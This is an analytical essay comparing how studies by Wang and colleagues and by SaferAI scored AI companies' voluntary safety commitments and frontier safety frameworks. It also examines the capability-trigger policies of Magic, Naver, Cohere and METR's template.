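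Default passes also make the gap between the leading developers and everyone else look smaller. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models. Excluding these passes lowers their average only from 74.4% to 73.7%, but lowers the average of the other ten companies from about 41% to 34%. The study's finding that Forum members do better therefore holds, and if anything the study understates the gap.

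Excluding criteria that don't apply seems the best rule for comparing what these companies do. But close rankings can still depend on someone's judgment about which criteria apply. If Anthropic could have worked on technical standards for marking content, that criterion should count as a zero in its total. Anthropic would then score 20 out of 27, or 74.1%, and fall behind Google.

The criteria on rewarding outsiders who report flaws raise a similar problem. Companies pledged to set up bounties, contests or prizes, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". The scorers turned these alternatives into two criteria and gave one point for each. Google had apparently kept its promise by adding AI to an existing programme, but it got only one point because it hadn't started a separate one. Inflection had started a pilot programme but missed the other point because it "did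 not have an existing bug bounty" to extend. By the logic of the default pass, Inflection should have received that point automatically, because the criterion didn't apply to it.

Merging the two criteria into one that a company can meet either way leaves 29 criteria. Anthropic and Google then tie at 23 points if criteria that don't apply count as passes. If those criteria are excluded instead, Anthropic scores 19 out of 25 (76%) and Google scores 23 out of 29 (79.3%). The study supports the conclusion that the two companies did about equally well, but not that Anthropic did better.

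### Two scores for Palantir

Wang and colleagues report two overall scores for Palantir, 36.7% in the text and 47% in their chart of individual scores. They also report two averages for weight security, 17% in the text and 23% in a chart of scores by commitment.

Both gaps come from Palantir's three criteria on weight security. Passing Palantir on them by default, instead of failing it, raises its score from 11 to 14 points out of 30, or from 36.7% to 46.7%. It also raises the sixteen companies' combined score for weight security from 8 to 11 points out of 48, or from 16.7% to 22.9%.

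The White House commitments study says in its text that eleven companies, including Palantir, got zero for weight security and that nobody got full marks. Its charts show ten companies with zero and Palantir with full marks. The authors probably changed their minds about whether the criteria applied to Palantir and updated only some of the numbers.

Wang and colleagues published the paper in August 2025 and revised it in September. In October they published a shorter version in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, and corrected some other errors there. The longer paper's text had listed Anthropic and Microsoft at 83.3%, the same as OpenAI, and Google at 80%. The conference version lists Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%, which matches the charts.

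Palantir's score stayed at 36.7% in the conference version, but the averages changed. The sixteen scores listed in the text average 52.5%, while the stated average is 53.3%. The 53.3% figure is correct if Palantir has 14 points and Scale AI has 12, as in the longer paper's chart, although the points in the detailed explanation of Scale AI's scores add up to only 11. The conference paper's abstract rounds the average up to 54%, and Wang and colleagues' abstract on the conference website still gives 52%.

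The conference version's passage on weight security is worse, because its numbers can't all be true. Wang and colleagues give an average of 22.9%, but they also say that eleven companies got zero and none got full marks. The other five companies got eight points in total, which makes the average 16.7%. The difference comes from points Palantir got for items that don't apply to it, but readers can discover this only from the longer version, because the conference version leaves out the detailed score tables.

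The main finding, that companies disclosed little about how they protect their weights, still holds because the average is low either way. But Palantir's score differs by ten percentage points depending on whether three criteria count as applicable, and nobody reading only the text would know that the authors had counted them both ways.

### From the industry's best model to each company's own

The pledge's original point of comparison was the industry frontier. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which the first seven companies signed in July, listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and, for images, DALL-E 2 among its examples of the models to surpass.

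This standard suited the first group, which was a small set of strong companies. An expert at CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, said at the time that the seven companies included most of the actors with the relevant expertise. The standard would have suited Cohere or Salesforce much less. Either could have released new models for years without building one that beat GPT-4, and the commitments on particular models would then never have applied to it.

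The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to models that were better than the signing company's own previous best. Cohere's next flagship was therefore covered if it was better than Cohere's last. A company no longer needed to know where the industry frontier was, and it couldn't avoid the commitments by staying slightly behind OpenAI.

Comparing a new model with the company's existing best has its own weaknesses. It doesn't track risk, because a small improvement on a weak model triggers the same commitments as a large improvement on a strong one. A developer with a very capable model can also release others that are just as capable without triggering the commitments, which apply only to models more powerful than its existing best. And if Palantir had no model of its own, it had nothing to compare a new one with.

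Wang and colleagues judged flagship models partly because the September wording refers to each company's most advanced model. But a flagship isn't always in scope. Salesforce signed in September 2023, and if it already had XGen-7B, released that year, the model didn't exceed the company's existing best. Inflection signed in July, when the wording used the industry frontier as the threshold, and could argue that its Pi 3.0 never passed it. On a strict reading, several criteria may not have applied to either company, though the scorers treated them as applicable.

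In September, the White House also added some flexibility that the scorers left out. The new preamble recognises that companies' responsibilities differ with their role in developing AI, and that managing risk depends on what each system can do. The list of dangers for red-teaming was also qualified, with companies promising to give significant attention to weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and societal risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

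The scorers used the July wording, without the qualifier, and required tests for every danger on the list. Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed. That standard is fair to Google, which signed in July and failed because its technical report didn't cover tool use and interaction between systems. It's unfair to Stability AI, which signed in September and makes image generators, because it required the company to show that its image model couldn't copy itself. Stability AI would have failed anyway, since it had published no evidence of testing for any particular danger.

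The September yardstick would have made the Seoul commitments much easier to grade. Mistral, Zhipu, Naver and Samsung would have had duties whenever they improved on their own best model, even if the new model was far behind the industry's best. Inflection and 01.AI would still have been hard to grade.

### Would tailored commitments help?

Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should stop asking very different companies for the same promises and instead tailor commitments to each company or to a role in the supply chain, such as developing models or building products on other companies' models. Their example is a separate 2024 White House pledge on sexual images made or shared without consent, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms.

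Tailoring the commitments by role would work well for Palantir, which would then be scored on something it does. Model developers could pledge to secure their weights, while companies that build on other people's models could pledge to control access to them and vet their suppliers. The governments would have to assign the roles in advance, because graders who decide afterwards can easily treat similar cases differently, as the scorers did with Palantir and Scale AI. The governments would also need to update the roles when a company such as Inflection changed its business.

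But roles explain very few of the free points. Of the 36, three went to Palantir because it had no model weights, and 33 went to companies that didn't generate audio, images or video. Anthropic and OpenAI both develop advanced models, but only OpenAI generated images. A pledge written for model developers would still have included watermarking, and a grader would still have had to decide how to score Anthropic on it.

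A condition would work better here than a role. The watermarking promise already had one, since it concerned content that a company's own systems created. The free points arose because scorers could enter only yes or no, even when the condition wasn't met. With a "not applicable" option, they could have kept the same promise for every company and left Anthropic's watermarking out of its total.

A company's role also doesn't indicate how capable its models are. Cohere and OpenAI both develop models, but a commitment that fits OpenAI's strongest system may be excessive for Cohere's. Roles also don't distinguish developers that keep their weights secret from those that publish them, which is one reason to interpret Meta's zero for weight security cautiously.

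Writing a separate pledge for each company could handle all these differences, but each company would then help choose what it is graded on, and it knows better than the government which promises would be easy to keep. Two companies could both score 100% after promising very different things. Tailoring therefore makes most sense for extra duties, such as Meta's and Microsoft's for their own platforms, on top of a common core. The core could contain things every signatory can do, such as reporting what its systems can't do and giving outsiders a way to report flaws, two things for which Palantir got no points.

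## One demanding checklist for twelve companies: SaferAI's study

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded twelve Seoul signatories on a rubric with no "not applicable" option. A company got zero for anything its safety framework left out, whatever the reason. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, gave Palantir full marks for securing model weights even though it had no weights to secure.

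Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI released the study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in December 2025 and later revised it. No company scored more than 34%. G42 came third, ahead of Google DeepMind, even though Stelling and colleagues don't count it among the frontier developers. The rubric therefore doesn't seem unfair to companies with modest models, although Naver and Cohere came last.

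### How the scoring works

Stelling and colleagues took their standard from industries that have managed serious dangers for decades, such as aviation and nuclear power. They adapted it from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and others, three of whom also worked on this study. The rubric has 65 criteria in four groups:

- risk identification (9 criteria): which dangers the company looks for, and how it works out the ways they could lead to harm
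- risk analysis and evaluation (15 criteria): how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model had become too dangerous
- risk treatment (21 criteria): the safeguards, the evidence that they work, and continued testing
- risk governance (20 criteria): who decides, who can object and who checks

Each group counts for a quarter of the total, so the nine criteria on identifying risks together count as much as the 21 on treating them. The weights of individual criteria differ even more. Covering the main risks in the research literature is worth 5% of the total, while a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports is worth less than 0.2%.

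The scorers gave each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. They published their reasons for all 780 scores.

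The standard is high. One risk tolerance criterion, for example, requires a company to quantify the greatest risk it will accept, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. All twelve companies scored zero on this criterion. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. SaferAI had already used 65 criteria and a 0–100% scale in the ratings it released in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

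### The ranking

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
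| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all companies combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

For the last row, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score any company got on each criterion and combined these scores using the normal weights. A company that copied the best of its competitors' promises would get 54%, three times the median. The remaining 46 points are for things that no company has promised in enough detail.

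Stelling and colleagues count Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the frontier developers. Those five average 25%, and the other seven 15%. But the two groups overlap a good deal. xAI got 16%, the same as Nvidia and less than Amazon, Microsoft or G42. It scored higher than Nvidia on identifying and analysing risks, but lower on safeguards and governance.

Differences of a point or so between companies' total scores mean little. Moving a company from 25% to 50% on a criterion worth 5% of the total changes its score by 1.25 points, which is more than the gap between Magic and Naver or between Meta and Google DeepMind.

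At least one score is also out of date. The scorers used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

### Rules that matter for unlike companies

SaferAI in effect applies the zero rule throughout. Its rubric doesn't adjust for how capable a company's models are or how many people it employs, so Cohere loses as many points as OpenAI does for having no plan to contain a dangerous model.

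The criteria do allow some flexibility. A company can get full marks for its coverage of risks without covering all of them if its reasons for leaving some out score above 50% on a separate criterion. So a company with weak models could explain why a particular danger doesn't concern it yet and what would change that. No company has scored above 50%, though OpenAI got exactly 50%. Cohere rejected several risks on the grounds that the research on them was immature, but it got only 10%, partly because it didn't explain what would change its mind.

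If a company's arrangements for outside verification of its security or misuse safeguards score higher than the safeguards and evidence it describes itself, the higher score counts. This should suit small companies, which could hire testers instead of building a large safety team. But the rule never changed a score, because no company's outside verification scored higher than its own work.

Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, although SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, had covered all public documents. They reasoned that a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. They also wanted a fairer comparison, because larger companies publish far more and so would have more chances to earn points.

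This choice probably helped Meta more than any small company. Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers research and other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Naver and Cohere still came last, even though the scorers ignored everything else the larger companies had published.

Stelling and colleagues' most awkward rule was to grade only the twelve companies that METR also lists as having published a policy. Their footnote on signatories without a framework lists Mistral, Zhipu and four others, but not IBM or Samsung.

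Cohere's thin framework therefore got the lowest score in the study, while Mistral and Zhipu weren't scored because they had published no framework. A reader who looks only at the ranking could easily conclude that Cohere is the least responsible of the three. Scoring only published frameworks makes sense for a study of what frameworks contain, but it gives a reluctant company a small reason not to publish one.

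If the eight signatories that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts as failures each got zero, Cohere would be twelfth out of twenty and the median would fall from 18% to between 10% and 11%. A zero would fit the scoring scale for most of the eight, because a company with no document has mentioned nothing. A zero would be unfair to Samsung, whose on-device framework might well earn some points. Listing the eight below Cohere in the main table, with a note on what each had published, would be a simple improvement.

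### How G42 finished ahead of Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind beat G42 in three of the four groups. Without governance, Google DeepMind would lead by about 23% to 20%. But G42 scored 38% for governance and Google DeepMind scored 12%, which put G42 almost four points ahead overall.

Three promises account for slightly more than G42's whole lead over Google DeepMind. G42 has a committee of managers, the Frontier AI Governance Board, to oversee its advanced models. It got 90% for this, and Google DeepMind got zero. G42 also promises annual external audits, for which it got 90% and Google DeepMind got 10%. Finally, it promises that employees will be able to report breaches anonymously, for which it got 90% and Google DeepMind got zero.

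None of this requires a powerful model. G42 can appoint a committee or hire an auditor even if it never catches up with OpenAI, so a demanding rubric doesn't automatically put companies with less advanced models at the bottom.

Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the frontier five scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. One explanation they give is that the leaders could learn from the others. Another is that ambitious promises are easier to publish when a company faces less pressure to carry them out. The second explanation seems plausible for G42's promises about dangerous models, but less so for its promise of annual audits.

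G42 also wrote its framework with its own position in mind. It presumes that one of its models is below a capability threshold if the model does worse on public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below that threshold. Its lowest security level requires no special measures. The scorers didn't penalise G42 for these allowances, and even cited the benchmark rule in support of a 75% score for how G42 decides whether to go ahead with a model.

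Google DeepMind's governance score is low partly because the company edited its framework. The second version named three councils that dealt with safety, but the third refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so the scorers lowered the company's mark. The councils may well still exist. In their summary of the company's strengths, Stelling and colleagues still praise it for having them, probably because they wrote that passage before the framework changed.

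A more serious complication, which Stelling and colleagues disclose, is that SaferAI designed the rubric and graded the frameworks but also helped write G42's. A company that took SaferAI's advice would naturally cover what SaferAI looks for. G42 also got 50% for outside review of its risk models because it had consulted METR and SaferAI.

SaferAI's reasons for its scores also show an inconsistency in G42's favour. G42 got only 25% for its internal audits because they check whether staff comply with a policy, not whether the safeguards work. Its external audits got 90%, even though G42 describes them in almost the same words, as verifying compliance. Anthropic got 75% for outside reviews with a similarly narrow scope.

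But these scores don't explain the ranking. If G42 got 25% for external audits and nothing for consulting METR and SaferAI, its total would fall to about 22%, still ahead of Google DeepMind. The weight given to governance matters more, since the two companies would be roughly level if governance counted for an eighth of the total instead of a quarter. So G42's document is better if governance matters as much as SaferAI thinks it does, but a better document is weak evidence that G42 handles risk better than Google DeepMind.

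### Where Naver lost its points

Naver's total was only 10%, although it got 90% for how often it plans to test its models and 90% for board oversight. Only Anthropic did better on planned testing frequency, with 100%, while Google DeepMind got 10% and OpenAI got zero. OpenAI also got 90% for board oversight.

Naver's two scores of 90 are on criteria that carry little weight. Testing frequency is worth 1.25% of the total and board oversight 2.5%, so together they add 3.4 points, about a third of Naver's overall score. Naver scored zero on 42 of the 65 criteria.

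In risk identification, Naver got some credit for covering loss of control and biochemical weapons, but none for explaining why it left out other dangers. It scored no more than 10% on any criterion in risk analysis, largely because it doesn't say what measurements would show that a model was dangerous. The testing timetable accounts for more than half of its 8% score for risk treatment, and the board accounts for half of its 18% score for governance.

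Some of the missing items make sense mainly for a company that expects to have a dangerous model. Nineteen criteria, worth 27% of the total, fit this description fairly well. They cover:

- how strong the safeguards must be once a model becomes dangerous, and why that is enough
- the safeguards themselves, including protection of model weights and measures to keep a model under human control
- checks that the safeguards keep working
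- tests that try as hard as a real attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities

If Naver's models can't help anyone build a weapon, the company has some excuse for leaving these out. The table shows how the three lowest scorers would fare if the grader treated all nineteen as not applicable.

| Company | SaferAI's score | Exclusion | Default pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 36% |
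| Naver | 10% | 12% | 36% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 33% |

Exclusion barely changes the scores. Naver gains about two points, and Cohere loses a little because safeguards are one of the stronger parts of its framework. But a default pass would put Magic and Naver above Anthropic's 34%, and Cohere about level with OpenAI. That would be absurd as a judgment on the frameworks, since most of the points would come from subjects the companies hardly discuss.

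Naver's low score therefore comes mostly from criteria that aren't about dangerous models, which account for 29 of its 42 zeros. These criteria include naming who is responsible for each risk, planning for incidents, protecting employees who raise concerns and sharing test results. A company could do most of these things for an ordinary chatbot.

### Should every company face the same standard?

Stelling and colleagues give several reasons for using one demanding benchmark. Regulators, investors and the public may expect AI companies to offer the same kind of assurance as other dangerous industries, and a high standard shows how far the companies fall short of that. Scoring every company on the same criteria also shows what is feasible, since a company can't easily call a promise impractical when a competitor has made it. If the rubric stays the same from year to year, observers can see which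 companies have improved.

The feasibility argument is the most convincing, and including companies outside the frontier strengthens it. Cohere came last overall but scored highest for deciding which risks deserve most attention. Nvidia scored highest for emergency procedures, partly because it promises regular safety drills. OpenAI could copy either practice. If the study had covered only the five leading developers, it would have missed these examples and the combined best score would have been lower.

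Stelling and colleagues admit, though, that a practice that works for one company might not work for another. The 54% figure combines one company's bank-like committee structure, another's detailed security and a third's testing timetable. Nobody has shown that a company with a small staff could do all of this at once.

The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is also partly an argument against using one checklist for every company. Aviation rules demand far more of an airline than of a private pilot, and nuclear regulators demand more of a power station than of a small research reactor. Everyone in those industries follows certain common principles, but the amount of work depends on how much harm an accident could do. SaferAI borrowed the principles without the scaling. A standard that followed these industries more closely would require somewhat less of companies whose accidents could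 do less harm.

The obvious objection to the study is that it penalises companies whose models pose little risk. A developer well behind the frontier may have no use for a detailed plan to stop a foreign government from stealing its weights. Writing one would take time away from problems its customers have, such as security flaws in code, and omitting it creates little danger. Yet the developer gets the same zero for omitting the plan that OpenAI would.

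This objection is partly right, but it explains less of the ranking than one might expect. Exclusion changes the scores of Magic, Naver and Cohere by at most two points. All three also score poorly on governance, where scores depend little on how powerful a company's models are. xAI, which does build frontier models, scored only 5% for risk treatment, lower than any of the three.

Company size can't explain the scores either. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia could certainly afford an internal audit department, which a small company might reasonably say it doesn't need, yet all four got zero on that criterion. Amazon and Microsoft have large corporate governance departments, but both got lower governance scores than G42.

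Excusing a company from planning because its current models are weak would also be risky, since its position can change quickly. Magic got 11% in this study. A grader who had excused it in 2025 would have dropped the criteria that were about to matter most, because by September 2026 Magic's model was doing about as well as xAI's on Magic's own mathematics test.

Many of the nineteen criteria don't require a company to have safeguards in place already. For example, a company can earn credit for keeping a model under human control by stating at what level of capability it would need control measures and why it expects to have them ready in time. A developer far from that level could write this in a paragraph. It would have trouble getting full marks, since the scorers also look for technical milestones and evidence, but it could score well above zero.

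The objection is stronger against criteria that require continuing work. Having outsiders repeat every dangerous-capability test makes sense for Anthropic, but it would be expensive and reveal little for a company whose model has just failed the easiest version of the test. The rubric would treat the two companies alike. A fairer version would give full credit for a cheap preliminary test and a clear rule for when the company would test further, which is roughly G42's approach.

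The objection also applies to how people are likely to read the totals. Naver's 10% and xAI's 16% look like similar failures, but a gap in xAI's safeguards matters much more if its models are more dangerous. SaferAI could make this clearer without changing any scores by separately reporting the nineteen criteria on preparing for dangerous models. Naver would then score about 5% on those criteria and 12% on the rest. The 5% might be excusable for now, but the 12% would be hard to defend for any company that signed the Seoul commitments.

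## Frameworks whose duties begin at a trigger: Magic, Naver, Cohere and METR's template

Magic, Naver and Cohere got the three lowest scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but each had a reason for promising less than OpenAI or Anthropic. Magic and Naver put off the demanding work until a measurable trigger, such as a benchmark score or a jump in training compute. Cohere set no trigger. It argued that a model's risks depend on who uses it and where, and said that its customers are businesses.

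A trigger is a simple way to make a company's duties grow with the capability of its models. While its models are weak, the company runs checks that take little effort. When a model becomes strong enough to reach the trigger, the company starts more demanding work, such as expert tests for dangerous abilities and protecting the model's weights from spies. This works only if the company notices that a model has reached the trigger and then does what it promised.

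### Magic's benchmark score

Magic wrote its AGI Readiness Policy before it signed the Seoul commitments, and METR mentioned it in a footnote as early as August 2024. The trigger, as METR quotes it, is a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The policy works like this:

1. At the end of a training run, Magic's engineers test the model on LiveCodeBench and on private coding benchmarks.
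2. If the model passes a threshold, they immediately tell the company's leadership and board.
3. Magic then adds a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy, before it develops its models much further or releases them.
4. If the tests aren't ready when a model passes the threshold, Magic halts development until they are.
5. If the tests show that a risk has crossed a "red line", Magic applies safeguards and, in the worst case, pauses development until it has dealt with the danger.

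The tests would cover cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and keep themselves running, and possibly biological weapons. Magic gave a rough danger level for each. A model would reach one level for cyberattacks if it cut an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws by at least a factor of ten.

A staff member also reports to the board every quarter on the latest scores and progress with the policy. After hearing from outside security and safety advisers, the board can raise the threshold if public evidence shows that stronger models can spread freely without a risk of catastrophe.

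The 50% figure made sense in 2024. METR's template for developers behind the frontier lists a score of 48.8% on problems from that spring for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time. So Magic would start the full tests once it had roughly caught up with the leaders of mid-2024. That August, METR thought language models gave would-be bioweapon makers little more help than a search engine did, so catching up with the leaders didn't yet look very dangerous.

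Magic has very probably passed the trigger since then. The best LiveCodeBench score had reached 91.6% by June 2026, according to AGI Clock (2026), a website that tracks benchmarks. In September, Magic reported that one of its models predicted unseen private code as well as the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that a larger one did better. These results aren't LiveCodeBench scores, but a company at this level is unlikely to fall short of what Claude could do in mid-2024.

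If Magic did pass the trigger, it needed a full set of tests before developing its models much further. It has certainly developed them further, and it says it won't stop scaling. It's harder to tell whether the tests exist. METR's index of policies gives revision dates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but only a publication date for Magic. The missing revision date is weak evidence that Magic hasn't changed its framework, because the index also shows no revision for Naver, which has replaced its own. Magic's staff report the scores to the board, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company halted, ran its tests and resumed, or ignored its trigger.

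### Naver's timetable and what replaced it

Naver's original framework (2024) scheduled evaluations mainly at fixed intervals. Naver planned to monitor for "loss of control", which it defined as AI severely disempowering the human species, and sorted AI systems into three levels. It would evaluate "frontier" AI every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It planned no regular evaluations for "hyper-scale" AI, and would decide later what to do about "future" AI.

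Naver probably meant a sixfold rise in training compute, since it wrote in a note to the PDF edition that the computing used to train a system gives an estimate of its capability. The rise can't be in a percentage score on a benchmark, because a model that already gets 20% of the answers right can't get 120%. If Naver meant compute, the rule would call for an early evaluation whenever it trained a model with about six times as much compute as before.

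Naver didn't specify what result would be alarming. Its general rule was to deploy a system only if the safeguards had proved effective. Its rules on misuse were more definite, and depended on whether a system had a general or a special purpose and how much it needed safety guardrails. Naver would deploy a general-purpose system with little need for guardrails and monitor it, but would hold back one with a high need until it had more safeguards. It would offer a special-purpose system with little need for guardrails only to authorised users, and wouldn't deploy one with a high need at all. The board, or its risk management committee, made the final decision.

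The three-month timetable may never have applied to Naver's own models. Naver defined frontier AI as systems with the highest capabilities available now or in the next few years. Its own HyperCLOVA X models were well behind that and seem closer to "hyper-scale" AI, the level with no regular evaluations. But Naver also wrote that large language models in general should have periodic reviews, so it may have meant to include its own. SaferAI's study gave Naver 90% for planned testing frequency, which was generous if the timetable didn't cover those models.

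Naver has since dropped the trigger. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), dated 7 July, has no three-month timetable, no sixfold rule and no loss-of-control category. It sorts risks by who might be harmed (users, the public, or what Naver calls the AI service ecosystem) and by what might be harmed (life and physical safety, economic value, or freedom from unjust discrimination). Naver then decides how much checking each service needs.

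Naver is strictest with high-impact services in a "special domain", which it assesses before launch and keeps evaluating afterwards. A special domain is an area that South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, counts as high-impact. For a narrow, low-impact service outside those areas, Naver sets up suitable safeguards and then deals with problems after launch.

Naver's reasons are practical, since its services increasingly combine its own models with other companies', and the same model can carry different risks in different services. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reported that Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, told a forum in Seoul that the challenge had grown from making one model safe to designing services that combine several.

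The new framework is still proportionate, but to a service's impact instead of a model's capability. This may well protect Naver's users better than the old rule did. Naver also created an AI Safety Center in March 2026, and the board still makes the final decisions. But the framework has no check that would alert Naver if the model behind a service became much more capable. Help with biological weapons could fall under protecting life, but Naver might not test for it unless the issue came up in a service's review.

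Naver's 2024 version was closer to the framework on severe risks that the Seoul signatories promised. The testing timetable was one of the five METR elements in that version, so Naver would probably get a lower count now.

### Cohere's case for judging risks in context

Cohere (2025) starts from how its customers use its models, for work such as summarising documents, searching financial records and answering questions about company policy, often on their own servers. Cohere argues that the risks in these settings differ from those of a public chatbot, so it estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be where a business would use the model, and gives four examples.

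| Harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Someone misuses a writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Someone asks for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

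Both low estimates rest on the controls that employers usually place on what staff do with company tools.

Cohere accepts that catastrophic risks deserve attention, but it considers the research too immature to guide its decisions. It says studies of biological risk look at access to information but neglect the other steps an attacker would have to complete, and don't systematically compare language models with other sources, such as the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", which it called "real-world risks" when it announced the framework (Cohere, 2025).

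Cohere therefore considers a new model ready to launch if the final evaluations show no significant regressions from the versions it has already launched. The chief scientist makes the decision.

Cohere's approach has much in its favor. Employers can already use AI to screen job applicants, and a biased summary can keep someone from getting a job. A bank employee using a monitored assistant is also unlikely to be making bioweapons. If Cohere had copied Anthropic's framework, Cohere's customers might have learned less from it about the problems they were likely to have.

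But a general-purpose model can also be used outside a bank. Cohere says that the same models in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. On its website, Cohere advertises its Command A+ model as "available open-source", and people who run their own copy have no employer watching them. Even within businesses, Cohere can't see what happens in a fully private deployment, so it depends on the customer to monitor misuse. The risk from malware may well be low among a bank's employees, but that estimate doesn't apply to everyone who can get the model.

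Cohere's criticism of the evidence was fairer in early 2025 than it is now. In its December 2025 analysis, METR dropped the search-engine comparison and instead quoted OpenAI's finding that some models, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI also defines its threshold for such help by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, roughly the kind of comparison Cohere found missing.

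Immature evidence is also a poor reason for having no trigger. Cohere could have named a score on a biology or hacking benchmark at which it would reconsider. Its launch test is no substitute, because it checks only whether a new model does worse than the last one, and a model could pass while being far better at planning a biological attack.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

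METR's draft, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for developers whose models are well behind the leaders'. METR describes its templates as illustrative and doesn't recommend them as they stand. A company that adopted this one would have a few duties immediately:

- run cheap benchmarks on its most advanced models during development and before release
- publish the scores with each release
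- work out how scores rise with training compute, and forecast when a model will reach the thresholds
- go over the scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months

The company could put off the rest, including thorough tests for dangerous abilities, strong protection for model weights, safeguards against weapons-related misuse and yearly outside audits. It could also put off "safety cases", which are written arguments that the next, larger model will be safe enough to train. A third party would have to approve each safety case.

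The company can put these off only while its models score below set thresholds on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and factual questions, and on tests related to particular dangers, such as biology laboratory protocols and finding software flaws. The company also must not have specially trained the models on chemical or biological data. METR leaves the thresholds blank but lists the scores of well-known models and human experts, so that a company can set its thresholds well below them.

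A single score at or above its threshold ends the deferral, which matters because one test can make a capable model look weak. A trigger based only on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, would have missed the risk from OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 7.6% while GPT-4o scored 39.0%. OpenAI found that o1-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which was enough for a "medium" risk rating.

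Once a model fails any of the conditions, the stricter measures take effect immediately and the company runs its first full evaluation. The company repeats the evaluation at least every six months and for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods). If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development until it can.

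These intervals aren't especially lenient. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR analysed in December 2025 also required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. However, METR warns that the template's stricter measures may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

METR's example thresholds refer to the frontier of early 2024. The Seoul text doesn't fix a date, so a company can stay below the frontier by improving more slowly than OpenAI. A fixed date is a better guide to danger, because a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a stronger one.

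But the date also means that the template would now delay a company's duties very little. A model that only matched GPT-4o as of May 2024 would probably cross the threshold, and most signatories that still train general-purpose models have probably reached that level. A company adopting the template today would be tempted to choose a later date. It could justify this if the newer models had turned out to be safe to release widely, which is also Magic's condition for raising its threshold, but not just because it was behind the leaders again.

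### Scoring a company that has only a trigger

Suppose a small developer's best model scores 30% on a coding benchmark, and models become dangerous at about 60%. The developer publishes a two-paragraph policy. Under the policy, it will run the benchmark every three months and publish the result. When a model reaches 45%, the developer will start building full dangerous-capability tests, which takes six months. A named manager is responsible, and the company will review the policy every year.

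METR's nine elements serve here as a uniform checklist. The developer gets credit for three of them (33%), which are its testing timetable, oversight and update process. The 45% trigger probably gets no credit, since METR didn't count Naver's sixfold rule as a capability threshold.

A different checklist asks only whether the trigger is measurable, monitored and early enough. A benchmark score is measurable, and the developer monitors it every three months. To be early enough, the trigger has to leave time for two delays. The developer may not notice for three months that a model has passed 45%, and it then needs six months to build the tests. That makes nine months. If scores rise by 5 points a quarter, the time between the trigger and the dangerous level is:

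(60 − 45) ÷ 5 = 3 quarters, or 9 months

So the developer passes all three questions, but with no time to spare. If its scores start rising by 10 points a quarter, it will have only four and a half months and will fail the third question. To pass at that pace, it would need a trigger of 30%, which the model has already reached.

The developer could fix this by promising, as Magic does, to halt development until the tests are ready. The model then wouldn't improve while the developer builds the tests, so four and a half months would be enough to cover the three months between checks. The promise would also add one element on METR's list, raising the total to 4 out of 9, or 44%.

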